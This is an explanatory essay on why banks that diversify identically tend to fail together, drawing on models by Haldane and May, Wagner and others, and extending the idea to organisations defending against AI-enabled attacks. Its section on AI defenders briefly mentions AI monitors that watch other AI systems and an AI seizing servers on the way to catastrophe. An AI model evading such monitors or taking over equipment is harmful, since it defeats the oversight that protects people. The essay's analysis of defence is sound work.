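# When diversification raises systemic risk: the lesson of banking for AI defence

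## Diversification, diversity and joint failure

Diversification means spreading exposure over several things so that trouble with any one of them does limited harm. It makes a single bank less likely to fail. But if all banks diversify in the same way, they all carry the same risks, and an event bad enough to ruin one is likely to ruin the others at the same time. This finding drew wide attention after the financial crisis that began in 2007, and it is one reason regulators now watch the financial system as a whole as well as each bank. It may also matter for organisations that defend against AI-enabled attacks or misbehaving AI systems, because many of them rely on the same models, tools and recommended practices.

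### What a bank holds and how it fails

A bank takes in money that it must pay back and lends most of it out. Its liabilities are what it owes, chiefly to depositors and bondholders. Its assets are mostly loans, along with some cash and government bonds. In a sound bank the assets are worth more than the liabilities, and the difference is the bank's capital. This is the owners' money, made up of what shareholders paid in and the profits the bank kept. Capital is a source of funding that the bank has already lent out or spent on something else, and Farag, Harland and Nixon, in the Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against picturing it as cash set aside. The bank has no duty to repay capital, so when a loan goes bad the owners bear the loss and depositors still get their money.

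The cushion is fairly thin. *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework* (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, 2026) puts the EU average at just under 6% in 2025, on a measure that counts all assets alike. Regulators mostly use a measure that gives risky assets more weight, and on that measure they require the larger banks to have about 11.2%.

A bank becomes insolvent when its losses exceed its capital, because it then owes more than it owns. It can also run out of cash while its loans are still good, because depositors want their money today and borrowers will repay over twenty years. Each problem tends to cause the other. Farag and colleagues point out that doubts about a bank's capital lead its creditors to withdraw. A bank short of cash may then have to sell assets at low prices, which reduces its capital. These forced sales, called fire sales, lower prices and cause losses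 for everyone else who holds the same assets.

Spreading loans across many borrowers makes a bank's losses easier to predict. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them not to repay. If it charges slightly more than 5% interest, it can expect to break even. Had it lent the whole £100 to one person, the interest would not cover the loss from a default. With many borrowers, losses in an ordinary year are close to the expected figure, and capital has to cover only the excess. This assumes that borrowers get into trouble for separate reasons. In a deep recession they do not, and the primer lists the chance that many borrowers default at once among the things banks may underestimate.

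### Two banks and two assets

Suppose a country has two banks, Valley and Coast. Each has assets of 100, owes 90 and has capital of 10, so a loss of more than 10 destroys it. The banks can lend to farms or to shipping firms. A poor harvest costs lenders 15% of their farm loans and a disastrous harvest costs them 25%, while shipping has a normal year in either case. What happens then depends on who holds what:

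| What the banks hold | Poor harvest | Disastrous harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Valley: farm loans only. Coast: shipping loans only | Valley fails | Valley fails |
| Both: half farm loans, half shipping loans | Neither fails | Both fail |
| Both: farm loans only | Both fail | Both fail |
| Valley: 65 farm, 35 shipping. Coast: 35 farm, 65 shipping | Neither fails | Valley fails |
| Valley: farm loans only. Coast: 88 shipping and a loan of 12 to Valley | Valley fails | Both fail |

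*Diversification* is something a single bank does. Valley lends half to farms and half to shipping, which cuts its loss in a poor harvest from 15 to 7.5, so it survives. The same split protects Coast in a poor year for shipping. But a disastrous harvest now costs each bank 12.5 and closes both, when it would otherwise have closed only Valley.

*Diversity* is a difference between banks. It is high when Valley lends only to farms and Coast lends only to shipping, even though neither bank is diversified. It is zero when both hold the same half-and-half mixture. This is uniform diversification, in which every institution spreads its risk in the same way. Haldane and May (2011) argue in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that in the years before the 2007 crisis, it was reasonable for each bank to diversify, but the result was less diversity across the system and more risk to it.

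Diversification and diversity can still coexist, as the 65/35 split shows. Both banks are diversified enough to survive a poor harvest, and they differ enough that only Valley fails in a disastrous one. The margins are narrow (Valley loses 9.75 in the poor harvest) and the example is invented, so it shows only that such a middle course is possible.

Banks can also be alike or different in ways other than the assets they hold. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, include banks' sources of borrowing and their systems for measuring risk. Two banks with quite different loans can still get into difficulty together if both depend on the same short-term lenders.

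*Concentration* is heavy reliance on one asset, supplier or tool. It is the opposite of diversification, but it can also lead to joint failure, which is the failure of several institutions at the same time from any cause. If both banks lend only to farms, even the poor harvest makes both fail. The usual advice to diversify is sound within limits. *Systemic Risk Analysis of Multi-Layer Financial Network System*, which models links among banks, firms and assets, concludes that a bank with a larger share of its assets in one market is more sensitive to that market, and recommends that banks spread their holdings. But diversified banks can also fail together, so an observer who sees two banks collapse on the same day cannot tell from the collapse alone whether they were concentrated or diversified.

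*Contagion* is the spread of failure from one institution to another through a link between them. In the last arrangement in the table, Coast owns no farm loans but has lent 12 to Valley, whose depositors have first claim on whatever Valley has left. After the disastrous harvest, Valley's assets are worth 75 and it owes its depositors 78, so Coast loses all 12 and fails. The harvest hurt Coast only through its loan to Valley. With a *common exposure*, several institutions carry the same risk, so one event hits them all directly.

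In the model that Haldane and May describe, losses on loans between banks shrink as they spread, because a failed bank's creditors share them. Losses that spread through falling prices grow as more banks fail. In *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett, Goodhart and colleagues (2009) observe that selling an asset when its risk rises is prudent for one bank, but if many sell, the price collapses and they all have to take further steps. A fire sale is thus a form of contagion that can spread between banks with no loans to each other, if they own the same assets. Similarity also makes the other forms of contagion worse. When one of several similar banks fails, the rest are probably already under strain, so Goodhart and Wagner expect the knock-on damage to be larger.

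Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, argued firmly that common exposures matter more than contagion in real crises. The failure of a single institution, such as the British bank Barings, can spread through contagion, but Borio considered such failures minor beside the crises in Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia, where many institutions had built up the same exposures during a boom. His judgement rests on a historical pattern that he himself calls highly stylised, and it predates the crisis of 2007, which gave economists much more evidence.

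### Systemic risk and the two aims of regulation

Systemic risk is the risk that so many institutions fail together that the system stops working. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), a joint paper by the IMF, FSB and BIS, defines it in finance as the risk of widespread disruption to financial services, caused by damage to all or part of the financial system, with serious consequences for the wider economy.

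Microprudential regulation is meant to keep each financial institution sound, while macroprudential regulation is meant to keep the financial system as a whole working. Borio compares a country's banks to the shares in an investor's portfolio. A microprudential regulator worries equally about a heavy loss on each share. A macroprudential regulator worries about a heavy loss on the whole portfolio, and so has to know which shares tend to fall together, which the microprudential approach leaves out.

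On a strict microprudential view, a financial system is sound if and only if every institution in it is sound. Borio rejects both halves of that claim. Some banks can fail without much harm to the economy. Making each bank sound may also not be enough, because a measure that protects one bank can endanger all of them once they all adopt it. In the example, a microprudential supervisor who compared the two specialised banks with the two half-and-half banks would see an improvement in each, since each can now survive a poor harvest in its own trade. The supervisor would have to compare the two balance sheets to notice that the banks had become copies of each other.

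Central banks now say publicly that such differences have value. In an April 2026 reply to the European Commission, the Eurosystem (2026), made up of the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks, called the diversity of European banks a source of systemic resilience. Regulators have not necessarily turned that view into rules.

### AI defenders and decentralised defence

An AI defender is any organisation, person or automated system that protects itself or others against AI-enabled attacks or misbehaving AI systems. Many defenders would not use the name. They include a volunteer who maintains a free software library and repairs a flaw before someone's AI agent finds it, a hospital that has to keep its records and machines running during a cyberattack, and a company that screens its staff's email for machine-written fraud. AI laboratories test and monitor their own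 models, and public agencies issue warnings and tell everyone else what to install. Some defenders are programs, such as monitoring systems, often AI models themselves, that check what another AI system is doing and raise an alarm or stop it.

No central authority runs all this, and some people think none should. Decentralised defence means protection by many separate parties, each with its own means, instead of by one powerful centre. The idea comes partly from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain (a record that many independent computers keep jointly). In late 2023 he published an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The essay set out a position called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, a follow-up written a year later, Buterin (2025) describes the core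 of this position as building technologies that favour defence over attack without handing more power to central authorities. He applies it to physical security, biology, computer security and the defence of public information.

The idea resembles an earlier proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it. *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes that Buterin puts more weight than Bostrom on speeding up defence and less on slowing down offence. Critics concerned with AI safety objected that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, too soon for defensive technology alone to be enough. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his essay, and discussed legal liability and even a temporary cut in the world's computing power in response. He suggested making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes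 it over on its way to causing a catastrophe. This would add many defenders, because anyone with a server would have a reason to secure it.

Buterin's main argument against relying on a central body is that it is often the source of the risk. He cites the World Health Organization, which in his account took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. When one body decides for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone. Decentralisation removes that danger, but it does not guarantee diversity. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop largely by themselves, with nobody in command, using air filters, masks and pocket devices that detect the virus after a software update. If most households owned the same device, one faulty update would leave them all without warning at the same time.

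Something similar happened to Ethereum. Its computers belong to many people, and each runs a program, known as a client, that follows the network's rules. For years almost all of them ran the same client, Geth. In *Ethereum in 30 minutes*, Buterin recalls attacks in 2016 that exploited a bug in the client and halted the chain. The developers fixed it, someone found another bug two or three days later, and this went on for a month. He says a network dominated by one client has a central point of failure, however many owners it has. He also says the mix of clients has since become much better.

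Ethereum's problem was concentration, because the whole network depended on one program. The banking result concerns a less obvious problem, which arises among institutions that did spread their risks. The usual security advice is to layer several protective measures, so that an attack that gets past one meets another. A defender who does this with recommended tools is diversified in the way that a bank with many kinds of loan is. But if all defenders layer the same tools, they are all diversified in the same way, and an attack that defeats the whole set at one hospital should also work at the next.

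The analogy with banks is imperfect. Loan losses add up, whereas an attacker may have to get past every layer of defence in turn, and it is not obvious what the equivalent of capital is for a software maintainer or a monitoring system. Does uniform diversification still expose AI defenders to joint failure, as it does banks, and if so, how could they reduce that risk without losing the protection that good shared tools provide?

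## Why the same mixture makes banks fail together

Valley and Coast each have half their money in farm loans and half in shipping, so both survive a poor harvest but fail in a disastrous one. Whether the country is better off with them than with two specialised banks depends on how often disasters happen and how much worse it is to lose both banks at once than to lose one. Economists have studied this trade-off in small mathematical models since the 1990s. In these models, sharing risks generally makes joint failure more likely, but how much that matters depends heavily on the assumptions about very large losses.

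### Counting the failures

In the simplest version, from Haldane and May, there are N banks and N kinds of asset, and the assets rise and fall independently. Each asset has a small probability ε of losing enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds only one asset, and no two hold the same one, any one bank fails with probability ε. All of them fail only if all N assets collapse at once, which has probability ε^N. If every bank instead holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical, so they all survive or all fail. Haldane and May give the probability of failure in this case as N^N ε^N / N!, where N! is 1 × 2 × … × N.

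They do not derive this formula, but it follows if each asset's loss is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible loss. An asset's margin is the amount by which its loss falls short of 1. A specialised bank fails if its loss exceeds 1 − ε, so that the margin on its one asset is below ε. A mixed bank fails if the average margin on its N assets is below ε, or equivalently if the N margins add up to less than Nε.

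With two assets, every possible pair of margins is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and equal areas are equally likely. The pairs that add up to less than 2ε fill a triangle in one corner. Its two short sides have length 2ε, so its area is (2ε)²/2, or 2ε². With three assets the corner is a pyramid with volume (3ε)³/6. With N assets the volume is (Nε)^N / N!, which is Haldane and May's expression. (This works as long as Nε is no more than 1, since otherwise the corner sticks out of the square.)

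If there are two banks and ε is 10%, the results are these:

| | Specialised banks | Identical mixed banks |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 2% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 2% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 18% | never |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2% |

The identical banks do better on every line except the last. Exactly one of the specialised banks would fail in 18 of every 100 periods. In 17 of those, the mixture saves the weak bank because the other asset does well enough to cover the loss. In the remaining one, the mixture causes the sound bank to fail too. For example, if farm loans end with a margin of 13 out of 100 and shipping loans with a margin of 5, a specialised Valley survives and a specialised Coast fails. Two mixed banks would each have the average margin of 9, and both would fail.

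Adding more assets makes both effects larger. With five banks, five assets and the same ε, mixing cuts the chance that a given bank fails from 10% to about 0.026%. It also makes the failure of all five 26 times as likely, but only raises the chance from 0.001% to 0.026%, or about once in 3,800 periods. Haldane and May conclude that the systemic risk is much larger when banks are identical, which is correct as a ratio. Many people would still accept the trade, given that at least one of the five specialised banks would fail in 41% of periods.

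### What a joint failure has to cost

Whether specialised or identical banks are better depends on how bad it is for both to fail together. Suppose the failure of one bank does 1 unit of harm and the failure of both does c units. If the harms simply add up, c is 2. The expected harm is 0.18 + 0.01c for the specialised banks and 0.02c for the identical ones, so in this example identical banks are worse only if c is more than 18. With five banks, the failure of all five would have to do about 2,000 times as much harm as a single failure, assuming the harms from fewer failures simply add up.

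These thresholds look like a strong defence of uniform diversification. But they compare it only with complete specialisation, and banks have choices in between.

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) proved a result that covers those choices. *Diversification Can Control Probability of Default or Risk, but Not Both* (2021) sets out the assumptions. Two banks each collect one unit of money, of which a share d comes from depositors. One bank invests in asset X and the other in asset Y. The two returns are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. A bank fails if its return is too low to repay its depositors. This is the two-bank calculation again, with ε equal to d divided by the maximum return. Wagner then lets each bank put part of its money into the other's asset. Joint failure becomes more likely than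 without sharing, however small that part is.

The economist Sherrill Shaffer had made the basic point in 1994 in *Pooling Intensifies Joint Failure Risk*. Wagner added a compact proof for any degree of sharing and an account of the harm to society.

The exact probabilities follow from the square of margins. If each bank puts a share r into the other's asset, with r between ε and one half, both fail with probability ε²/(1 − r), and a given bank fails with probability ε²/(2r(1 − r)). The table keeps ε at 10%, and its last two columns give the expected cost as a percentage of the cost of a single failure.

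| Share in the other bank's asset | A given bank fails | Both fail | Expected cost if c = 5 | Expected cost if c = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 23 | 35 |
| One fifth | 3.1% | 1.25% | 10 | 25 |
| One third | 2.25% | 1.5% | 9 | 27 |
| One half | 2% | 2% | 10 | 34 |

A bank gets most of the protection from moving the first fifth of its money into the other asset. Moving more does little for the individual bank and keeps raising the chance of joint failure. If a joint failure costs five times as much as a single one, the best split is for each bank to keep two thirds in its own asset and put one third in the other. This is close to the 65/35 split that lets one bank survive a disastrous harvest. If a joint failure costs 17 times as much, the best split is 80/20.

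In general, the best share is 1/(1 + √(c − 1)), which is one half when c is 2 and smaller when c is higher. When c exceeds 82, it is best not to share at all. Wagner similarly concludes that full diversification is no longer desirable once joint failures bring additional costs, and that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

The threshold of 18 therefore applies only to a narrow question. Uniform diversification stops being the best arrangement as soon as two failures together cost more than two failures apart, but the gain from moving away from it is modest at first. When c is 5, the best split improves on identical banks by only a tenth.

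### Why two failures cost more than twice one

Several mechanisms could push c above 2. Wagner (2009), in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*, notes that one bank's failure harms others, for instance by making lenders suspicious of every bank or by raising the cost of borrowing. The harm is greater when the other banks are also close to failure, as similar banks tend to be. In Wagner's 2010 paper, a failed bank's assets sell for less when other banks have to sell too. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, assume that the financial system recovers more slowly when many institutions collapse together.

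*Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012) shows that the conflict can arise even when banks do no damage to each other. In the simple version of its model, one depositor has money in two banks. A bank that does well repays in full, and a bank that does badly suffers a run and repays less. Losing a second pound hurts the depositor more than losing the first, so losing part of both deposits is more than twice as bad as losing part of one. Each bank cares only about its own survival, so it chooses the most diversified portfolio and ignores the risk that the depositor will lose money at the other bank at the same time.

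Suppose the depositor's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook assumption. If a failed bank pays back half of each deposit, two failures are about 2.4 times as bad as one. If it pays back only a tenth, they are about 3.9 times as bad. Both figures are above 2, so some difference between the banks is worth having. But they are far below 18, so if losses followed the pattern of the square, the depositor would still prefer two identical banks to two specialists.

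In Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi's model, the conflict between banks and depositors arises only when depositors dislike risk and banks choose from a common pool of assets. If depositors did not mind risk, two failures would be exactly twice as bad as one, and depositors would want what the banks want. If each bank had its own set of independent assets, it could diversify without coming to resemble the other. Banks in this model always want to diversify fully. A 2011 paper by Wagner, which Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi summarise, found instead that investors who fear having to sell at the same time as everyone else may give up some diversification to be different.

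### Why large losses matter so much

Everything so far assumes that all losses up to a fixed maximum are equally likely. In finance, however, small losses are common and large ones are rare, and the important question is how rare the very large ones are.

Under a normal distribution, the bell curve, extreme losses are almost impossible. If losses exceed a certain size in one period out of a hundred, they exceed twice that size about 6,000 times less often. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the probabilities fall much more slowly. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) describes the standard case, in which the probability of a loss greater than x is roughly proportional to x^−α. A lower α, called the tail exponent, means more frequent extreme losses. Doubling the size of the loss makes it 2^α times rarer, which is 8 times if α is 3 but only 2.8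 times if α is 1.5.

Fat tails also change how large losses arise. Bouchaud explains in *Fat Tails and Diversification* that many things have to go wrong together to produce a large total loss when tails are thin, whereas one catastrophic item is enough when they are fat.

Suppose α is 1.5 and a specialised bank fails in one period out of a hundred. A bank that splits its holdings equally between two assets has half as much in each, so an asset has to lose twice as much to ruin it, and such a loss is 2.8 times rarer. But either asset can now ruin the bank, so its chance of failure falls only from 1% to about 0.71%. If the other bank holds the same mixture, both fail together, and the chance of joint failure rises from 0.01% to about 0.71%.

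The same comparison for other kinds of loss shows that the result depends heavily on the tail of the loss distribution. In each row, a specialised bank fails 1% of the time. The last three rows assume that a single large loss causes each failure, an approximation that is most accurate when failures are very rare.

| Distribution of losses | Chance that a half-and-half bank fails | Cost of a joint failure, in single failures, above which identical banks are worse than specialists |
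|---|---|---|
| Even, up to a maximum | 0.02% | 198 |
| Normal | 0.05% | 49 |
| Heavy-tailed, α = 3 | 0.25% | 8 |
| Heavy-tailed, α = 1.5 | 0.71% | 2.8 |
| Heavy-tailed, α = 1 | 1% | 2 |

In the first two rows the threshold keeps rising as failures become rarer. For evenly distributed losses, it rises from 18 when a specialised bank fails 10% of the time to 198 when it fails 1% of the time. In the heavy-tailed rows it settles at 2^α. The risk-averse depositor who gets back a tenth from a failed bank, and for whom two failures are 3.9 times as bad as one, should therefore prefer identical banks if losses are normal and specialised ones if α is 1.5. With five banks and an α of 1.5, specialised banks are better if the failure of all five is more than about 11 times as bad as a single failure, compared with 2,000 times for evenly distributed losses.

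*The simple economics of bank fragility* (2005) makes a related distinction for banks whose holdings overlap but aren't identical. If losses are normally distributed, the potential for systemic breakdown is weak, because the link between the banks fades as losses become more extreme. The link persists if losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Student t. For example, if two banks each keep two thirds in their own asset and one third in the other's, and α is 1.5, the single-loss approximation implies that when one fails, the other also fails about 52% of the time, however rare failures are.

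In Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden's model, whether diversification by individual institutions harms society depends critically on how losses are distributed. They derive the exact conditions under which limits on risk sharing would help. Under those conditions, the best outcome for society involves less sharing and a lower chance of massive collapse. In their summary of the model, Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi name heavy tails and high correlation within an asset class as the features that weaken the case for diversifying. In a later book, *Heavy-Tailed Distributions and Robustness in Economics and Finance*, Ibragimov, Ibragimov and Walden (2015) suggest that the Glass–Steagall Act, the 1933 American law that separated deposit-taking from investment banking, may have helped to prevent massive collapses, though the model alone cannot establish this.

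Ibragimov and Walden show that when α is below 1, spreading money over several risks makes even a single investor more likely to suffer a disastrous loss. With two assets and an α of 0.5, a bank that splits its money equally between them fails about 1.4 times as often as a bank that holds only one. Neither the bank nor society gains from diversification in this case, so their interests don't conflict. The conflict is sharpest when α is a little above 1, where each bank still gains slightly by diversifying but the system loses a great deal.

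### Measuring how different banks are

Two banks and two assets are easy to compare by eye, but a regulator faces many of each and needs a way to measure how alike the banks are. Beale, Rand, Battey and colleagues (2011) proposed one in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*.

In their model, bank i puts a share X_ij of its money into asset j. Asset j then suffers a loss V_j, which may be negative, meaning a gain. The bank's total loss is

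Y_i = Σ_j X_ij V_j,

that is, the loss on each asset multiplied by the bank's share in it, added up over all the assets. The bank fails if this total exceeds its capital. The losses are independent and follow a Student t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, which has a tail exponent of 1.5. If k banks fail at once, the cost to society is k^s. The exponent s expresses how much worse it is when failures coincide:

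| Value of s | Cost of two failures together | Cost of ten failures together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,000 |

Beale and colleagues looked for the arrangement of holdings with the lowest expected cost. When s was 1, this was uniform diversification, because the costs of individual failures add up and whatever makes each bank safest is also best for the system. When s was 1.2, the banks in the best arrangement still diversified, but each favoured different assets. When s was 4, each bank specialised almost fully in its own asset.

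An s of 1.2 is enough because of the heavy tail, even though it makes the failure of two banks only 15% worse than two separate failures. When there are two banks and failures are rare, the best ratio of a bank's own asset to the other's is (c − 1) raised to the power 1/(α − 1). With an α of 1.5, that power is 2. An s of 1 then gives a 50/50 split, an s of 1.2 gives roughly 63/37, and an s of 4 leaves less than half a percent in the other bank's asset. Moving away from the uniform mixture raises each bank's own risk of failure only slightly, because the mixture gave it little protection.

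Beale and colleagues described a whole system with two numbers. D is the average distance between the banks' portfolios. G measures imbalance, or how unevenly the system's holdings are spread across the available assets. Two banks that both hold only farm loans have a D of zero and a high G. For two half-and-half banks, both numbers are zero. In the terms used for Valley and Coast, D measures diversity, and G reflects the danger of every bank crowding into the same few assets.

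In the model, these two numbers largely explain the expected cost to society, so a regulator could judge the danger fairly well without simulating every bank. The regulator would still need to know in detail what each bank holds to calculate D.

Beale and colleagues also found that requiring a minimum D could reduce the capital banks need for a given level of systemic safety. In the two-bank version, if α is 1.5 and a joint failure costs five times as much as a single one, the best arrangement has each bank keep about 94% in its own asset. These banks could hold about a third less capital than identical half-and-half banks and still impose the same expected cost on society. But with less capital, each would fail more than twice as often as a half-and-half bank, which a supervisor responsible for preventing individual failures would see as a serious deterioration.

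### How far to trust the models

These are toy models, and Haldane and May call theirs one. They add that more realistic versions consistently lead to the same conclusion. That assurance is not entirely independent, because the work they cite on the danger of sameness includes a then unpublished study by Beale and colleagues, which May co-wrote.

Better support comes from economists who changed the assumptions. *Diversification Can Control Probability of Default or Risk, but Not Both* replaces Wagner's uniformly distributed returns with normal ones, and ordinary diversification still makes joint failure more likely. Wagner extends the analysis from shared assets to insurance between banks and to financial integration. Tasca and Battiston (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *Diversification and Financial Stability*. In their model the economy is in either a good or a bad state, and banks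 hold claims on each other whose value falls when the debtor becomes more likely to fail. Full diversification can then be the wrong choice even though no single asset has unusually heavy tails. A bad state could have this effect because, if the average asset loses more than a bank's capital, a bank that spreads its money evenly has no chance of being saved by holding an asset that did better.

In *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020) accept Wagner's theorem but object to how he measures risk. They find that diversification lowers both individual and systemic risk when risk is measured by value at risk, as banks commonly do. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some fixed small probability.

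Systemic risk depends on how many banks fail, which a measure of total losses may not show. When two banks swap equal parts of their portfolios, their combined losses stay the same and only the division between them changes. A disastrous harvest costs Valley and Coast 25 in total whether they specialise or share, but if they share, both fail.

The 2021 paper, which extends this earlier work, also finds an exception to Wagner's result when banks can take short positions, which gain value when an asset falls. If Valley bets against shipping while Coast bets against farming, the chance of joint failure goes down. The banks are then more diverse, since they are making opposite bets and whatever ruins one tends to help the other. But joint failure isn't the only thing that matters, because these bets can also make each bank more likely to fail. If each bank in the evenly distributed model with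 an ε of 10% bets as much against the other's asset as it started with, the chance that both fail falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the chance that a given bank fails rises from 10% to 30%.

Some of the assumptions are harder to defend. Beale and colleagues' tail exponent of 1.5 is lower than many estimates for ordinary investments. Ibragimov and Walden collect published estimates for shares and share indices, including about 3 in one study and 3 to 5, 2 to 4 and 1.5 to 2 in three others. Estimates below 1 exist for some operational losses and for the returns from technological innovation. With an α of 3, the best two-bank split is still uneven, but the pull away from 50/50 is much weaker. The best split is about 79/21 when s is 4 and 53/47 when s is 1.2, where most of the effect is gone.

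A lender also cannot lose more than the full value of a loan, whereas losses under a true power law have no upper limit. Ibragimov and Walden showed that their results still hold when losses are limited, provided that the limit is high enough for the number of risks in the portfolio. This condition restricts how far the results apply to banks. If a bank has capital of 10 for every 100 of assets and spreads those assets evenly over 20 independent loans, the complete loss of one loan costs it 5, and it survives unless other loans fail too. A bank with a few large positions, or with contracts that can lose more than it put in, is closer to the heavy-tailed case.

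Most of these calculations also treat the underlying assets as independent. When all assets fall together in a deep recession, specialised banks fail together as well, so keeping them different helps less. For a rough estimate using the normal model, suppose a bank fails whenever its return is below average, which is unrealistically often but keeps the arithmetic simple. Two specialised banks then fail together 25% of the time if their assets are unrelated and 33% of the time if the correlation between them is 0.5. For identical banks the figure is 50% in both cases.

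The value of s is even harder to estimate. Beale and colleagues assume it in their model, and the recommended arrangement ranges from identical banks to almost completely specialised ones depending on the value chosen. An s of 1 would mean that a crisis is no worse than the same number of failures spread over many years, which few people who have lived through a banking crisis would accept. But a regulator can't use the model to determine whether the right figure is closer to 1.2 or to 4.

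## Why careful institutions become alike

A regulator may not know how much worse it is for banks to fail together than separately, and banks have little reason to find out. A bank can lend prudently and diversify its loans, yet still end up with nearly the same balance sheet as its competitors. Economists have offered several explanations for this, none of which requires anyone to be reckless.

### Who pays for a joint failure

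In the two-bank calculation with an ε of 10%, if a joint failure costs five times as much as a single one, society does best when each bank puts one third of its money into the other's asset. Suppose Valley and Coast start there and each then looks for a way to make itself safer. The last column gives the expected cost to society as a percentage of the cost of a single failure.

| | Valley fails | Coast fails | Both fail | Expected cost |
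|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have one third in the other's asset | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.5% | 9 |
| Valley moves to half and half | 2% | 2.25% | 1.75% | 9.5 |
| Coast does the same | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10 |

With each move, a bank becomes safer and the country becomes worse off. Economists call this an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. If Valley fails, its owners lose their capital and no more, whether or not Coast fails on the same day. The additional harm from a joint failure falls on others, such as firms that can no longer borrow from any bank. Valley's owners therefore get the whole benefit of their bank's safety but bear little of the harm from a joint failure.

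This kind of externality does not always make banks too similar. Wagner studied a system of many banks that divide their money between two assets. A bank that moves towards the average mixture becomes more like most other banks but less like the few that are even more specialised than it is. Some banks may therefore end up too close to the average and others too far from it. Wagner found that banks generally tend to be too similar when joint failures also harm the wider economy, for instance by causing a shortage of credit. Real crises seem to meet that condition. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, cite an estimate that banking crises over 25 years cost 15–20% of a year's national output.

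### Why it can pay to fail with others

Acharya and Yorulmazer's own explanation is that governments tend to rescue banks when many fail at once, but not when one fails alone. In their game, two banks each choose one of two industries to lend to. Either all the loans to an industry are repaid or none are, and how one industry does is independent of how the other does.

Some invented numbers help to follow the reasoning. Each bank has a 10% chance of failing. A bank that stays open expects a further profit of 10 in the next period. Outside investors are less skilled at running a bank and could make only 7 from the same assets, so they would pay at most 7 for them. The banks can work out in advance what will happen in each case:

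1. If both survive, each carries on and expects to earn 10.
2. If only one survives, it buys the failed bank for 7 and expects to earn 10 from it, a gain of 3. The regulator prefers this to a rescue, because the sale brings in money and the assets stay with a skilled owner. The failed bank's owners get nothing.
3. If both fail, no bank is left to buy them. The regulator can sell them to outsiders, which wastes 3 per bank, or rescue them and give up the 7 that each sale would have brought in. Finding public money at short notice has a cost of its own, through higher taxes for example. If that cost is below about 43 pence per pound, a rescue is cheaper.

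If the banks choose different industries, each has a 9% chance of being the only survivor, which is worth an extra 3, and a 9% chance of being the only failure, which leaves its owners with nothing. If they choose the same industry, neither can happen. Each bank gives up the chance to buy its rival cheaply, but if one fails, both fail and the regulator rescues them. If the owners keep all their shares, the rescue is worth 10 to them, so they choose the same industry. This raises the chance of a joint failure from 1% to 10%.

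In general, the banks choose the same industry if a rescue is worth more to the owners than the bargain they would get as sole survivors. The regulator could change the outcome by taking at least 70% of the shares in any bank it rescues, which would leave the owners with 3 or less. But owners with a small stake may run the bank for their own benefit. If they need more than 30% to behave well, the regulator cannot take enough. It could instead threaten to close both banks, but once both have failed, rescuing them is cheaper than closing them, so the banks have no reason to believe the threat.

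Banks in this game put all their money into one industry, so they become alike by concentrating their investments. Acharya and Yorulmazer report that in an extended version of the game, where each bank can mix a shared asset with one of its own, banks still put too much into the shared asset.

They also find that small banks have more reason to herd than large ones. A large bank can expect a rescue whether or not a small one also fails, and it can afford to buy a small bank that fails, so it prefers to invest differently. A small bank cannot buy a large one and can expect a rescue only if both fail. One study they cite found that American regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. This fits the theory, but the regional banks may simply have believed that the large ones knew more.

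There is better evidence that governments treat widespread failure more gently. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite another study, of large banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s, which found that governments were slower to close or take over a failing bank when the country's other banks were weak. They acknowledge that no direct evidence links such policies to herding.

### Being wrong in company

Managers may also copy each other to protect their own careers. In *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931), written just after a banking crisis in Germany, John Maynard Keynes described a "sound" banker as one who is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him. In the same essay he called bankers blind and said very few people had foreseen the fall in prices that was ruining the bankers, so he was not claiming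 that they had seen the danger and followed the crowd anyway.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed how a manager who does see the danger might still follow others. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which they are. Able managers receive useful information about the investment, while the others receive noise. Employers judge who is able from both decisions and the investment's outcome. The managers care only about that judgement.

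Suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all see the same clue, which is right three times out of four, and the others in effect toss a coin. The investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. The first manager has invested, but the second manager's clue is unfavourable. If employers assume that each manager acts on his or her own clue, they will put these probabilities on the second manager being able:

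| The second manager's decision | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invest, like the first manager | 64% | 50% |
| Decline | 50% | 17% |

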